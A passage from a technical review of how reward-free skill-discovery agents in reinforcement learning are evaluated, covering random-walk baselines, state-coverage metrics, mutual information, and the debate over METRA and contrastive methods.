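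The round 0 result is also puzzling. With only single moves, the agent's farthest distance should have averaged 39.1, but the reported average is 29.3, more than three standard errors too low for 30 runs. The reported average and spread, 29.3 and 18.2, are closer to those expected for the *final* distance, 25.2 and 19.1. However, Machado and Bowling describe the measure as the distance to the farthest point, and the mismatch may have some other cause. If the whole row did contain final distances, the geometric prediction for round 5 would drop to about 187, and the reported 298.9 would be just under two standard errors above it.

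The experiment supports only the first of the five claims that "on purpose" might stand for, that the agent beat uniformly random single moves. The distances are no evidence for the second, that it beat an aimless agent that holds its course, though the data are too noisy to rule this out. The experiment did not test the other three, which concern control, goal pursuit and intention, because the agent chose its options at random and nobody checked whether a given option led to the same place each time.

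On an open ring, distance travelled cannot show that an agent is purposeful rather than just persistent, because no agent can get farther than one that picks a direction and never changes it. Distance can distinguish the two only in an environment with walls or other features that keep such an agent from getting far.

*Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) still links persistence to purpose. It says that exploration over longer stretches of time "allows the agent to be purposeful", and cites Machado and Bowling. By their definition, the coin-tossing agent would also be purposeful.

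### Repeating a random action

Persistence is also useful in practice. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) modifies ε-greedy, a standard method in which an agent usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best but takes a random one with probability ε. The modified version, εz-greedy, repeats the random action for a random number of steps. Amin and colleagues class both methods as "blind" exploration because the exploratory moves use no information about the environment. Although the agents in these experiments learned from task rewards, their exploration had no aim.

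Dabney and colleagues compared three distributions for the duration: exponential (the geometric distribution above), uniform up to some limit, and zeta, where the probability of n steps is proportional to 1/n^μ. They tested these on a chain of states where the agent had to keep moving right to reach larger rewards. With short durations, the agent switched too often to reach them, while very long durations kept it exploring, so it never used what it had learned. The zeta distribution gave the best compromise because most of its durations are short but a few are very long.

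They point out that some models of animal foraging have the same form. In a *Lévy flight*, an animal picks a random direction and follows it for a time drawn from a long-tailed distribution. Under certain conditions, this is the best way to find food in unpredictable places. Researchers disagree about whether animals move like this. Codling and colleagues wrote in 2008 that simpler mixtures of random walks could produce many of the patterns that biologists had attributed to Lévy movement.

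With μ = 2, the value that Dabney and colleagues used in most of their experiments, about 61% of the durations are a single step. They capped durations at 100 steps in some agents, which makes the average about 3.2. That average understates how far an agent travels. By the general rule above, an agent with these durations would typically be 139 states from its start after 1,000 steps on a line, as far as one with fixed runs of 19 steps. If the durations were geometrically distributed with the same average, it would typically be only 73 states away.

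To measure the effect on exploration, they used *first-visit times*. They ran an agent that only explored, recorded the step at which it first reached each state, gave states it never reached the maximum number of steps, and averaged over many trials. They did this in four small environments:

- DeepSea, a grid where only one sequence of actions earns the reward
- an open 23-by-23 grid
- MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley
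- CartPole, where a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it

The repeating agent covered the states much better than the ordinary random one, and agents that explored this way also learned the tasks better. On the open grid, Dabney and colleagues put the goal away from the walls and outside the start's row and column, so that a single straight run could not reach it.

DeepSea shows how much persistence can help. In a twenty-row version, the agent must choose the same diagonal move on all twenty steps. If it picks randomly between the two available moves at each step, its chance of success is about one in a million per attempt. If it instead repeats actions for zeta-distributed durations, there is about a 1.6% chance that its first choice will be the right move and last at least twenty steps. An observer who saw only the path would think the agent's success was deliberate.

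On 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, adding blind repetition to a strong agent called R2D2 raised the median score from 16.44 to 17.77 and cut the average shortfall from human level from 0.102 to 0.077. Adding a reward for novelty instead lowered the median to 11.14 and raised the shortfall to 0.151. The novelty reward and a similar method often did better than blind repetition on the games where exploration is hardest, but blind repetition did much less harm on the others.

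The advantage of repeating actions depends on each action having similar effects in different states. When Dabney and colleagues shuffled the effects of the two actions in DeepSea separately for every state, repeating an action was no better than picking a new one each time. If an agent reliably reaches distant states in an environment where repetition doesn't help an aimless agent, persistence can't explain its success.

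Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much force to apply to each joint, and random actions can be persistent there too. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) uses random signals in which a number β sets how strongly successive values are correlated. At β = 0 the values are independent and the agent keeps changing direction near its start, while a higher β produces longer sweeps. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that correlation matters most when the effects of actions add up over time, because independent actions then tend to undo earlier progress.

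Some persistent methods are unsuitable as baselines. *Locally Persistent Exploration in Continuous Control Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) describes a method, based on the physics of polymer chains, that keeps the agent's path from doubling back over short stretches. It does this partly by measuring how far the visited states have spread out. The agent therefore does not move blindly, and beating it is a different test from beating persistence alone.

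### How ecologists test for persistence

Ecologists have the same problem with animals, which tend to keep moving forwards whether or not they have a destination. Ahmed's *On random walk models as a baseline for animal movement* describes how the field moved from simple random walks to *correlated random walks*, in which each step tends to point in roughly the same direction as the last.

A test based on this model goes back to Kareiva and Shigesada, who in 1983 derived a formula for how far a correlated random walk should get. The ecologist records an animal's path as a series of moves and measures three things: the average length m of a move, the variability b of those lengths (their standard deviation divided by m), and the average cosine c of the angle between one move and the next. If the animal turns left as often as right, Codling and colleagues give the expected squared distance from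 the start after n moves as

m² [ n((1 + c)/(1 − c) + b²) − 2c(1 − cⁿ)/(1 − c)² ].

For 100 moves of equal length with c = 0.8, the typical distance from the start is about 29 times the length of one move. It would be 10 times without persistence and 100 times on a straight line. The ecologist then compares the predicted curve with the squared distances that the animals actually covered. The formula predicted these distances well for cabbage white butterflies laying eggs, so short-range persistence was enough to explain how far they got. In other cases the formula did not fit, and the movement must have been more complicated.

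The same test would work for a reward-free agent. The researcher would measure persistence from the agent's own behaviour instead of having to guess a run length. But if the agent moves in a perfectly straight line, c is 1 and the model also predicts a straight line. The test may therefore be least informative about the skills that go farthest in open space.

How distance grows over time also helps distinguish persistence from a preferred direction. Once a persistent walk has lasted much longer than its typical run, its squared distance grows in proportion to n, so four times as many steps take it about twice as far. If a walk has a consistent preferred direction, its squared distance eventually grows with n², so four times as many steps take it four times as far. Running an agent for 1,000 steps and again for 4,000 would show which pattern it follows.

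Neither result shows whether the agent has a destination. A current that carries an animal also makes the squared distance grow with n², and an animal that heads for a nearby place and stops there may cover less distance than a persistent wanderer. Codling and colleagues describe a procedure for detecting movement towards a target by tracking how the distance to the end of the path shrinks, but it has about a 30% chance of classifying an aimless persistent path as an aimed one. Researchers who can move the target or the start therefore learn more by doing so than by analysing one path more closely.

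### Building a fair baseline

Simulating an aimless agent is the most reliable way to find out what it would score, and most of the effort goes into making the comparison fair.

1. **Match the steps and the action repeat.** Many game-playing agents choose an action once and repeat it for several frames. On a line, 1,000 choices repeated four times each give a typical displacement of 126, while 4,000 separate choices give 63. The baseline needs the same number of choices and the same number of repeats, as well as the same start states and the same measure of distance or coverage.

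2. **Match the run lengths.** Record how long the trained agent keeps doing the same thing, then give those run lengths to an agent that picks its actions at random. Use the whole distribution and not just the average, because a few long runs account for much of the distance. If the agent holds one skill for a whole episode, include a baseline that holds one random action for a whole episode. For continuous actions, use correlated noise with a similar persistence.

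3. **Measure the drift.** Dabney and colleagues warn that an agent may drift if several of its actions have the same effect. Suppose an agent on a line has three actions, two of which move it right. Picking uniformly among them takes it 333 states to the right in 1,000 steps on average, farther than the average in any round of the ring experiment. Slopes, currents and gravity can have the same effect. Running the random agent in the actual environment includes the drift automatically, whereas a formula for an unbiased walk leaves it out.

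4. **Report every run.** Repeat both the training and the baseline with many random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and publish all the distances. An average of 300 could mean that every run went about 300 states or that three runs in ten went 1,000 and the rest went nowhere. Selection needs the same care. If researchers show the farthest of sixteen skills, they should compare it with the farthest of sixteen aimless runs. For a simple random walk of 1,000 steps, the median final distance is about 21 states, but the median for the best of sixteen is about 64.

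## State-space coverage

State coverage counts the distinct states an agent visits along a path or set of paths, whereas distance from the start state depends on a single point of a path. Many skill-discovery methods aim for a wide range of behaviours rather than one long trip, and coverage is often their main score.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose three agents each take 1,000 steps on an endless square grid. The first walks in a straight line. The second walks in a spiral, going one step right, one up, two left, two down, three right and so on. The third picks every move at random.

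| Path | Final distance from start (moves) | Distinct squares visited |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Spiral | 24 | 1,001 |
| Random walk (average) | 36 | about 366 |

The straight line and the spiral cover the same number of squares because neither ever returns to one, although the straight line ends about forty times as far from the start. The random walk ranks above the spiral by distance but visits little more than a third as many squares, so that ranking would be strange if the aim were to search the area around the start.

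A robot moves continuously and almost never returns to exactly the same state, so researchers divide the state space into cells and count the cells it enters. The score depends on the size of the cells. If each cell is ten squares wide and ten high, the straight line enters 101 cells and the spiral only 16, so they no longer tie. The score depends even more on which variables define the cells. If the cells record only the horizontal position, a straight line upwards scores 1 and the spiral scores 32.

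### Policy, queue and total coverage

Several later papers adopted or adapted the coverage measures that Park and colleagues defined in METRA. For three walking robots, Ant, Quadruped and Humanoid, METRA divides the floor into 1-by-1 cells by x and y position and counts the cells the agent visits. For HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that moves only forwards and backwards, it counts intervals of length 1 along x. In Kitchen, where a robot arm can move a kettle or open a microwave, it counts how many of six predefined tasks the agent happens to complete.

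They then compute coverage from three different sets of trajectories:

- **Policy coverage** uses 48 trajectories from the current policy, one for each of 48 randomly drawn skills, with no randomness in the choice of actions.
- **Queue coverage** uses the latest 100,000 training trajectories.
- **Total coverage** uses every training trajectory so far.

Policy coverage is the most informative measure of what the agent can do now. During training, an agent picks its actions partly at random, so it can reach new cells by accident. Without that randomness, any difference between two trajectories must come from the skill, the start state or the environment. If the start state and environment are the same every time, the difference must come from the skill.

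The coverage score describes the set of skills as a whole. Ten skills that each cover 20 separate cells score 200, and so does a set in which one skill covers 200 cells and the other nine visit only cells among those 200. Researchers therefore often plot each skill's trajectories in a different colour, and the plot can be more informative than the score.

Total coverage can never fall, because a cell counts permanently once the agent has visited it, even if the agent tumbled into it and could never get back. Total coverage also combines behaviours that the agent could produce only at different times. A different team, Park and colleagues, whose 2026 method is called GenDa, trained METRA and found that the same skill vector produced different trajectories at different stages of training. Total coverage includes all of these trajectories, though at any one stage the agent could produce only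 the latest.

Queue coverage drops old trajectories, but slowly. METRA collects eight trajectories per training round, so the first one leaves the queue only after 12,500 rounds.

Total coverage is the weakest of the three measures as evidence of purpose, but it is still worth reporting. Some agents explore different regions in different rounds, and policy coverage would miss most of what they found. For collecting varied data for later learning, an accidental visit is also as useful as a deliberate one.

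### Entropy, diffusion time and cover time

A count of cells gives a cell that the agent crossed once as much credit as one where it spent most of its time. *State-visitation entropy* takes the time into account. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, define how much of its time a policy spends in state s as

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

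The sum runs over all steps t, and P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in s at step t. As before, γ is the discount factor, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The entropy is then

H = −Σ d(s) ln d(s),

where this sum runs over all states. H is 0 if the agent never leaves one state. With N states it is at most ln N, which the agent reaches by dividing its time equally among them.

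Two agents that visit the same 100 cells have the same coverage, but their entropies can differ. An agent that spends 1% of its time in each cell has an entropy H of 4.61, while one that spends 90.1% of its time in one cell and 0.1% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.78. The number of equally visited cells that would give the same entropy is e^H, which is 100 for the first agent and about two for the second.

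With continuous states, researchers usually estimate entropy from the distance between each recorded state and its nearest neighbours. This estimate is sensitive to noise, so a robot standing still with noisy sensors appears to visit many different states. Xiao and colleagues added noise during training and compared their method, SD3, with CIC, a skill-discovery method that maximises an entropy estimate. On later tasks without noise, CIC kept about 72% of its usual performance and SD3 kept about 86%.

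Two other measures describe how quickly an agent that chooses at random gets around. One is the diffusion time of Machado and colleagues. Let h(s, g) be the expected number of steps from state s until the agent first reaches g. Then h(g, g) = 0, and for every other state

h(s, g) = 1 + Σ P(s′ | s) h(s′, g),

where P(s′ | s) is the probability that the agent's next state is s′. If the agent picks an option that lasts k steps, it adds k instead of 1. Diffusion time is the average of h(s, g) over all pairs of different states. *Cover time* is the expected number of steps until the agent has visited every state. If T(g) is the step at which it first reaches g, the cover time is

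C = E[max T(g)],

with the maximum taken over all states. Diffusion time averages over destinations, whereas cover time waits for the last one.

On a ring of N states, an agent that takes only single random steps has a diffusion time of N(N + 1)/6 and a cover time of N(N − 1)/2. For the 4,096-state ring from 2016, these are about 2.8 million and 8.4 million steps. An agent that always moves right needs only 2,048 and 4,095 steps, so on an open ring these measures are no better than distance at telling purpose from persistence.

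Both also need a finite list of states, and both become infinite if the agent cannot reach any one of those states. This rules them out for most robots, so counting cells remains the practical choice there.

### METRA against eleven earlier methods

In 2023, Park and colleagues compared METRA with eleven earlier methods. Four of these learn skills, six mainly explore, and one, LEXA, learns to reach goals. The main coverage results come from eight training runs per method. METRA had the best policy coverage in most environments and was the only skill-discovery method that learned to move Quadruped and Humanoid around using camera images. It also had the best coverage in most comparisons with the exploration methods, even though those comparisons mostly used total coverage, a more generous measure. In Kitchen, nearly every method reached the maximum total coverage, so Park and colleagues used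 queue and policy coverage there.

Most of the exploration agents moved chaotically and covered little of the floor, even with Ant, which didn't have to work from images. Park and colleagues attribute this to the size of the state space. Ant's state has 29 variables, so even dividing each into just "low" and "high" gives 2²⁹, or about 537 million, combinations. Only two of the variables give Ant's position on the floor, so an agent rewarded for anything new can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

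So the exploration agents may have been doing what their rewards encouraged, but the score didn't measure most of it. They might well have beaten METRA if the score had counted cells defined by joint angles. METRA also had an advantage on x and y because it rewards movement along whichever dimensions take the most steps to cross, and on an open floor these are the two horizontal ones. When Park and colleagues plotted the two-dimensional map that METRA had learned for Ant, it closely followed the robot's x and y position, the same two variables used in the score.

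The result still matters, because people who build walking robots want them to go places rather than twitch their legs on the spot. But the comparison shows only that METRA covers more floor, not that it covers more of the state space. Its ranking against the exploration methods also depends partly on computing speed, because Park and colleagues compared them after equal amounts of real time rather than equal numbers of steps.

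### Deciding which states should count

Later papers often changed the definition of coverage, usually to exclude unneeded states. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* measures Ant's coverage as the share of cells that 48 sampled skills enter within a square from −30 to 30 in both directions. The square matches the region that the robot might have to reach in later tasks. A robot that runs 100 units in a straight line gets credit only for the part inside the square, so skills score higher by filling the square than by going far beyond it. By this measure, a version of METRA that accounts for the environment's symmetry beat the original on both Ant and Quadruped.

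Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, measure what an agent can reach by combining skills. They use a four-room grid with a tool in each room, and the state records the agent's position and which tools it has picked up. From a given start, they run every possible skill sequence of a given length and compute the share of all states where at least one sequence ends. With 16 skills, there are 65,536 sequences of length four. They plot this share against sequence length and use the area under the curve as the score.

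Their method rewards each skill for changing one chosen variable and penalises it for changing the others. They applied it to three existing skill-discovery methods:

| Original method | Score before | Score with focused skills |
|---|---|---|
| Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) | 0.35 | 1.86 |
| Eysenbach and colleagues' method (DIAYN) | 0.62 | 1.69 |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 |

The improvement is large, but the agent did not have to discover that tools matter, because Colaço Carr and colleagues assigned two skills to each tool and the other eight to the agent's position. The experiment also shows how much the choice of variables matters. Some of the new skills fetch an object and return to the start, and a score that recorded only the agent's final position would not distinguish them from skills in which the agent never moved.

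With a larger state, coverage can also reward damage. In another of their grids, the agent can trample three plants, and the state records which ones it has destroyed. A careful agent sees only one of the eight combinations of healthy and trampled plants, so a clumsy agent can reach up to eight times as many states.

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) scores coverage by adding 1 for each safe 1-by-1 cell the robot visits and subtracting 1 for each unsafe one. The method builds on METRA and multiplies the reward for each step by a weight between 0 and 2, which is low near states that a teacher has labelled bad and high near states labelled good. For most tasks the teacher labelled only 40 stretches of 20 steps each. In these experiments the teacher was a program following fixed rules, so they don't show how the method copes with the full range of human mistakes.

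| Method | Ant North | Ant Range | Ant Hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| METRA | −1,425.8 | −1,247.4 | 1,179.0 |
| COLLIE | 1,333.2 | 362.2 | 1,149.2 |

In Ant North the robot should head north, in Ant Range it should stay within a certain area, and in Ant Hole it should avoid a hazard. METRA's score in Ant North implies that it entered at least 1,426 unwanted cells on average, all of which ordinary coverage would have added to its score. In Ant Hole, where most of the floor was safe, the difference between the two methods is well within the variation from run to run.

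These changes make sense if the aim is a useful robot, but the measure then reflects less of what the agent does by itself. High safe coverage shows that the robot's behaviour fits what someone else wanted, and it fits partly because of the labels.

### Coverage and later tasks

Researchers also judge skills by using them to do tasks. In a typical test, they freeze the skills after training and add a second policy, the controller, which picks a new skill every few dozen steps and learns from a task reward. The total reward the controller collects is the *downstream task return*. Park and colleagues found that METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best return on five such tasks. Four were to reach particular places, and the fifth was to jump hurdles while running. We would expect an agent with good coverage of the floor to do well at these tasks.

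In other tests, high coverage did not guarantee high return. Park and colleagues, who developed GenDa, tested METRA's skills on Quadruped. The robot reached randomly chosen goals 81% of the time when it started from the position used throughout training, but only 4% of the time when it started from random positions. Coverage did not reflect this drop because it was measured on trips from the usual start. They also trained a version of their own agent without the component that hides the robot's location from the policy. Its coverage stayed high, but it struggled with random starts. They call high coverage "necessary but insufficient" for skills that transfer well.

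Some tasks don't even require broad coverage. Luan and colleagues also tested each skill directly on tasks with penalties for entering hazardous regions. In the Ant Range task, DIAYN's skills had an average return of 210, compared with −1,149 for METRA's and −913 for COLLIE's. DIAYN's robot hardly moves, so it rarely incurs penalties. But COLLIE's best skill had a return of 674, compared with 265 for METRA's best and 245 for DIAYN's. A controller that can choose the right skill would therefore do best with COLLIE's set, while one that picks at random would do best with DIAYN's.

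Xiao and colleagues found a similar split. In a two-dimensional maze, CIC covered the most ground, but the paths of its skills were heavily mixed. SD3 covered slightly less and kept its skills apart. They then pre-trained agents on three simulated robots and briefly fine-tuned them on each of twelve tasks. Averaged over the middle half of the results, SD3 reached 77% of an expert's score, CIC 75% and METRA 61%. APT, an exploration method that METRA had been compared with in 2023, reached 68%.

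METRA scored 951 at making a two-legged robot stand, close to the best score of 962. It scored only 200 at making a four-legged robot walk, no better than the 229 of DDPG, the basic learning algorithm underneath all these methods. These scores don't fit the explanation that METRA did badly because some of the tasks, such as standing still, don't involve travel. Learning to cover ground did not help it learn to walk on demand, at least with this algorithm and this amount of further training.

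Return also depends on how the skills are used. In *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether METRA could reach goals in a large maze without further training. It reached 33% of the goals when it chose a skill at the start and kept it, and 78% when it chose again at every step. The skills, and hence their coverage, were the same in both cases.

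### Comparing scores from different papers

A coverage of 1,000 in one paper and 500 in another may say nothing about which agent explores better. The definitions alone differ too much:

| Work | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (METRA) | 1-by-1 cells of floor, for walking robots | Number of cells |
| Park and colleagues (GenDa) | The same for most robots, but cubes 0.01 wide for a swimming fish | Number of cells |
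| *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* | Cells inside a chosen region | Share of the region |
| Zhang and colleagues | Distinct coordinates on a map | Number of coordinates |
| Luan and colleagues | 1-by-1 cells of floor, for walking robots | Safe cells minus unsafe cells |
| Colaço Carr and colleagues | Final states, including collected objects | Area under a curve of shares |

The number of trajectories also greatly affects coverage. Suppose a robot has learned only to walk in a straight line, and each time it walks in a random direction from the middle of a 60-by-60 square to the edge. It will enter about 39% of the 3,600 unit cells in 48 walks and about 98% in 480, even though its abilities haven't changed. Using 48 trajectories, as METRA does, is now fairly common, but Zhang and colleagues instead describe sampling the whole range of skills thoroughly.

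Environments with the same name may also differ. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* changed the coloured floor of METRA's image-based Quadruped so that the colours vary outwards from the centre. Floor colour can affect scores. When Park and colleagues gave GenDa's Quadruped unfamiliar floor colours after training, its score fell from 331 to 268 on plain floors and to 206 on floors with a gradient. Without the component that hides location, the score fell from 335 to 137 and 78, respectively.

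The safest comparisons are between methods that the same researchers ran in the same environment with the same settings. Even those results may not hold in other environments, so a claim that one method has better coverage should name the environment. Zhang and colleagues found that their method, RSD, covered less ground than METRA and LSD with a simulated ant on an open floor but more than either in three mazes. On an open floor, every direction is equally promising, so it makes sense to practise them all equally. In a maze, most directions end at a wall, and RSD does better by practising the skills that are still improving.

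### High coverage without purpose

Coverage can falsely suggest purposeful behaviour, most simply when the state would have changed anyway. If the state includes a clock, an agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps visits 1,001 distinct states. Traffic, moving platforms and other agents can also increase coverage in this way. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing the trained agent's coverage with that of an agent that does nothing. The comparison doesn't account for processes that the agent starts by accident. A ball that rolls away after one chance kick can enter a new cell at every step, though the agent acted on it only once.

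Floor coverage also ignores how the robot moves. Luan and colleagues point out that a robot at a given position may be standing or fallen over. If the cells record only x and y, a robot that tumbles across the floor scores as well as one that walks. They therefore included a task in which HalfCheetah must cover ground without flipping over. COLLIE scored 215.6, METRA 187.2 and LSD 71.2. Adding posture to the cells is another solution, but a robot could then raise its score by finding new ways to fall over.

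The lowest possible score can be above zero. A robot that starts where four cells meet would score 4 by shuffling on the spot, and DIAYN's skills scored about 4 in several of the Ant tasks. This minimum hardly matters next to scores above 1,000, but it can matter in a small environment or with very fine cells.

The robot that walks in random directions, regardless of its skill vector, is the hardest of these cases to detect. It covers a large share of the square, stays on its feet, and scores far higher than an agent that does nothing would. Switching off the randomness in its actions may not reveal the problem, because tiny differences in its starting posture could still send it in different directions. Researchers have to run the same skill several times and check whether the robot ends up in the same place.

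## Whether the chosen skill decides where the agent goes

If an agent runs one skill ten times and finishes in ten different places, the skill isn't controlling where it goes, however much ground the runs cover. Researchers usually measure this kind of control with *mutual information*, which compares how uncertain an observer is about the skill before and after seeing a state that the agent reached:

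I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

H(Z) is the entropy of the skill, calculated like the entropy of visited states. H(Z | S) is the skill's average remaining entropy once the observer knows the state, so it is small when the skill is easy to infer from the state.

### Four skills and four corners

Suppose an agent in the four-room grid draws one of four skills with equal probability, so that H(Z) is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. Only the state at the end of the episode counts. Compare three sets of skills:

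| What the skills do | Where the agent ends up | H(Z \| S) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill leads to its own corner | Four corners | 0 | log 4 |
| Every skill leads to a random corner | Four corners | log 4 | 0 |
| Each skill holds its own posture, one step from the others | One spot | 0 | log 4 |

With random corners, the chosen skill doesn't control where the agent goes. The agent still visits the same corners as the agent with fixed corners, and equally often, so the two score the same on distance and coverage. With postures, the skill does control what the agent does, and mutual information is as high as it can be with four skills, but the agent never leaves its spot.

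A skill can also have partial control over where the agent goes. If the agent reaches the chosen skill's corner 70% of the time and each of the other corners 10% of the time, the mutual information is 0.45, only about a third of the maximum.

The result also depends on which states count and on where the agent starts. Suppose one skill always moves the agent five squares to the left. If the starting square varies, the final square may reveal little about the skill, even though the skill works perfectly. Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), an early skill-discovery method, avoids this problem by using I(Z; S_T | s₀), the information that the final state gives about the skill when the start is known. DIAYN uses every state along the way, including those near a shared starting point, where its skills can't be told apart. Its score can therefore be well below the maximum even if every skill ends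 in a different place.

### Letting a classifier guess the skill

To calculate H(Z | S) exactly, researchers would need p(z | s), the true probability of each skill given the state. They rarely know it, so they train a classifier q(z | s) to guess the skill and use the inequality

I(S; Z) ≥ E[log q(z | s)] − E[log p(z)],

where E means the average over skills and the states they lead to. Replacing the true probabilities with guesses can only lower the average logarithm, so the right-hand side is a lower bound. The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the guessed probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero only if the classifier is exactly right.

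With fixed corners, a classifier that gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9 yields a bound of log 0.9 − log 0.25, or 1.28, slightly below the true value of 1.39. With random corners, the best classifier gives every skill a probability of 0.25 and yields a bound of 0. A classifier that confidently picks one skill for each corner yields a bound well below 0.

A high bound is therefore good evidence of control if researchers calculate it on new runs, since the classifier might have memorised the runs it trained on. A low bound is harder to interpret, because the skills may be random or the classifier may be poor.

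The average of DIAYN's reward, log q(z | s) − log p(z), equals this bound. An agent trained with DIAYN therefore has high mutual information because it was rewarded for it, just as a METRA agent goes far because it was rewarded for that. This matters less for control than for purpose, because whether a skill determines the final state is a fact about the agent's behaviour even if training produced it.

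### DIAYN and the skills that stood still

Eysenbach and colleagues knew in 2018 that skills could be distinguishable without being meaningfully different. Their remedy was to make each skill act as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable. The full objective is

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z),

where the last term is the entropy of the actions under each skill. An agent that moves randomly close to the territory of another skill will sometimes stray into it, and the classifier will then guess wrong. Skills should therefore move apart to leave room for their own randomness.

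Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, in a grid world, the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills, and each skill spends equal time in all of its states. With four skills in the four rooms, each skill would move around 26 of the 104 open squares rather than stand still.

In one experiment, six skills spread out from the centre of an empty box. In another, the skills left a shared hallway to separate in the room beyond. Ant learned to jump and to walk along curves, but never in a straight line.

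Later researchers mostly got less movement. Park and colleagues wrote that methods based on mutual information often produce simple, static behaviours. Zhang and colleagues found that DIAYN struggled to get past the first corner in three mazes. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) trained DIAYN in four small grid worlds and found that different skills visited only slightly different states. They suspected that the skills were static, and their maps of visited squares showed the agent favouring corners and other easily recognised places.

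The reward's design may explain the gap between theory and practice. A classifier that identifies the skill with high confidence in familiar states may be unable to identify it in a new one, so the agent loses reward by exploring until the classifier learns to identify the skill there. The entropy term encourages exploration, but Eysenbach and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.1.

In Kayal and colleagues' experiments with simple symbolic observations, DIAYN agents achieved the highest coverage of any method in three of the four environments once they had also trained on the task. However, this was total coverage, which doesn't measure what the finished skills can do. Coverage was poor when the observations were images, and Kayal and colleagues suspected that the classifier distinguished the images poorly.

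### The dispute over METRA

Park and colleagues blamed mutual information itself. It depends only on probabilities, so four skills that reach different corners get the same score as four that hold different postures. For METRA they replaced it with the *Wasserstein dependency measure*, which takes distance into account. Imagine each skill's final states as a pile of sand. The measure is the amount of sand that must be moved to give every skill the same pile, multiplied by the distance it moves.

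In the four rooms, the other three corners are 14, 14 and 20 moves from any given corner. If each skill leads to its own corner, giving every skill the same mix of corners means leaving a quarter of its probability in place and moving a quarter to each of the others. The average distance moved is (0 + 14 + 14 + 20)/4, or 12. With four postures one step apart, it is only 0.75. If the corner is random whatever the skill, it is 0, because every skill already has the same mix. These figures count movement between states only. Like mutual information, the measure is therefore positive only when the skill affects which state the agent reaches, but it also increases with the distance between those states.

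Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, disagreed with the diagnosis. They argued that mutual information could largely explain METRA's success after all. Write Δ for φ(s′) − φ(s), the agent's movement on its learned map in one step. A known lower bound on the mutual information between the skill and a step is

E[Δ · z] − E[log E′ exp(Δ · z′)],

where E′ averages over randomly drawn skills z′. The first term is METRA's reward. The second makes the bound *contrastive*: it penalises movement that would also match other skills. Zheng and colleagues show that METRA's penalty on long steps is approximately the same as this second term, so that METRA learns its map by nearly maximising a bound on mutual information. For a two-dimensional map, their theory predicts a slope of 0.25 between the two quantities, and they measured 0.23 in a trained Ant agent.

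Their proof applies METRA's limit to the average step length, whereas Park and colleagues apply it to every step. The trained agent's squared step length averaged 0.988 but varied enough to imply that some steps exceeded the limit. METRA's total reward is therefore only approximately a lower bound on the temporal distance travelled.

This step of the proof is less convincing than Zheng and colleagues' experiments. METRA's algorithm credits each short step with at most 0.001 towards the average, so short steps can hardly make up for long ones. Zheng and colleagues leave out this cap because it is so small, but a small cap makes the limit strict. In their experiments, changing the cap made little difference to Ant's coverage, with two runs per setting.

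METRA trains the policy, unlike the map, on the first term alone. Zheng and colleagues found that omitting the second term is important. They call that term "anti-exploration" because including it discourages the agent from moving far on the map. In their account, METRA's policy maximises a bound on mutual information plus an extra term that encourages exploration.

To test this account, they built a simpler method, *contrastive successor features* (CSF). It learns the map directly from the contrastive bound, with the second term multiplied by 5, and keeps METRA's reward for the policy. Its *successor features* are a prediction of the agent's total future movement on the map, with later movement counting for less. Multiplying this prediction by z gives the expected reward for a skill. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks, with ten runs each:

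| Task | Coverage | Time spent at commanded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | About equal | CSF better |
| HalfCheetah | About equal | About equal |
| Quadruped | METRA better | METRA better |
| Humanoid | About equal | METRA slightly better |
| Kitchen | About equal | METRA better |
| Robobin (a robot arm that reaches and pushes) | CSF much better | About equal |

They also changed one component at a time and measured Ant's coverage. METRA did just as well when they replaced its objective for the map with the contrastive bound. CSF failed to discover skills when they put the second term back into the policy's reward. It also failed badly when they replaced Δ · z with other ways of scoring how well a step matches a skill.

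These results support both sides. A method can match METRA without invoking Wasserstein distance, so Park and colleagues were wrong if they meant that mutual information can't be part of a good method. But CSF stopped working when its policy maximised the bound alone, which is close to their original complaint. The importance of Δ · z also supports their side. Mutual information doesn't depend on how it is estimated, so if it were the whole explanation, the scoring formula shouldn't matter so much. Both methods reward displacement on a map, which probably explains much of their success.

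The disagreement continued after the paper was published. In 2026, *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* still described the reliance on KL divergence as a limit on coverage. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* instead objects that METRA's skills move as fast as possible through the state space, which may not be desirable. Rho and colleagues based their humanoid's skills on DIAYN rather than METRA, since a classifier can recognise a punch or a step from the postures during the movement, even if the movement ends where it began.

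### Empowerment

Mutual information can also measure how much an agent's individual actions affect what happens next. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is an agent's influence over its environment as it can perceive it. *Potential* empowerment measures how many different outcomes the agent could bring about, whereas *realised* empowerment measures how many it does bring about. For a single step, the realised version is

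I(S′; A | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, S′),

which is how much the next state reveals about the action, given the current state.

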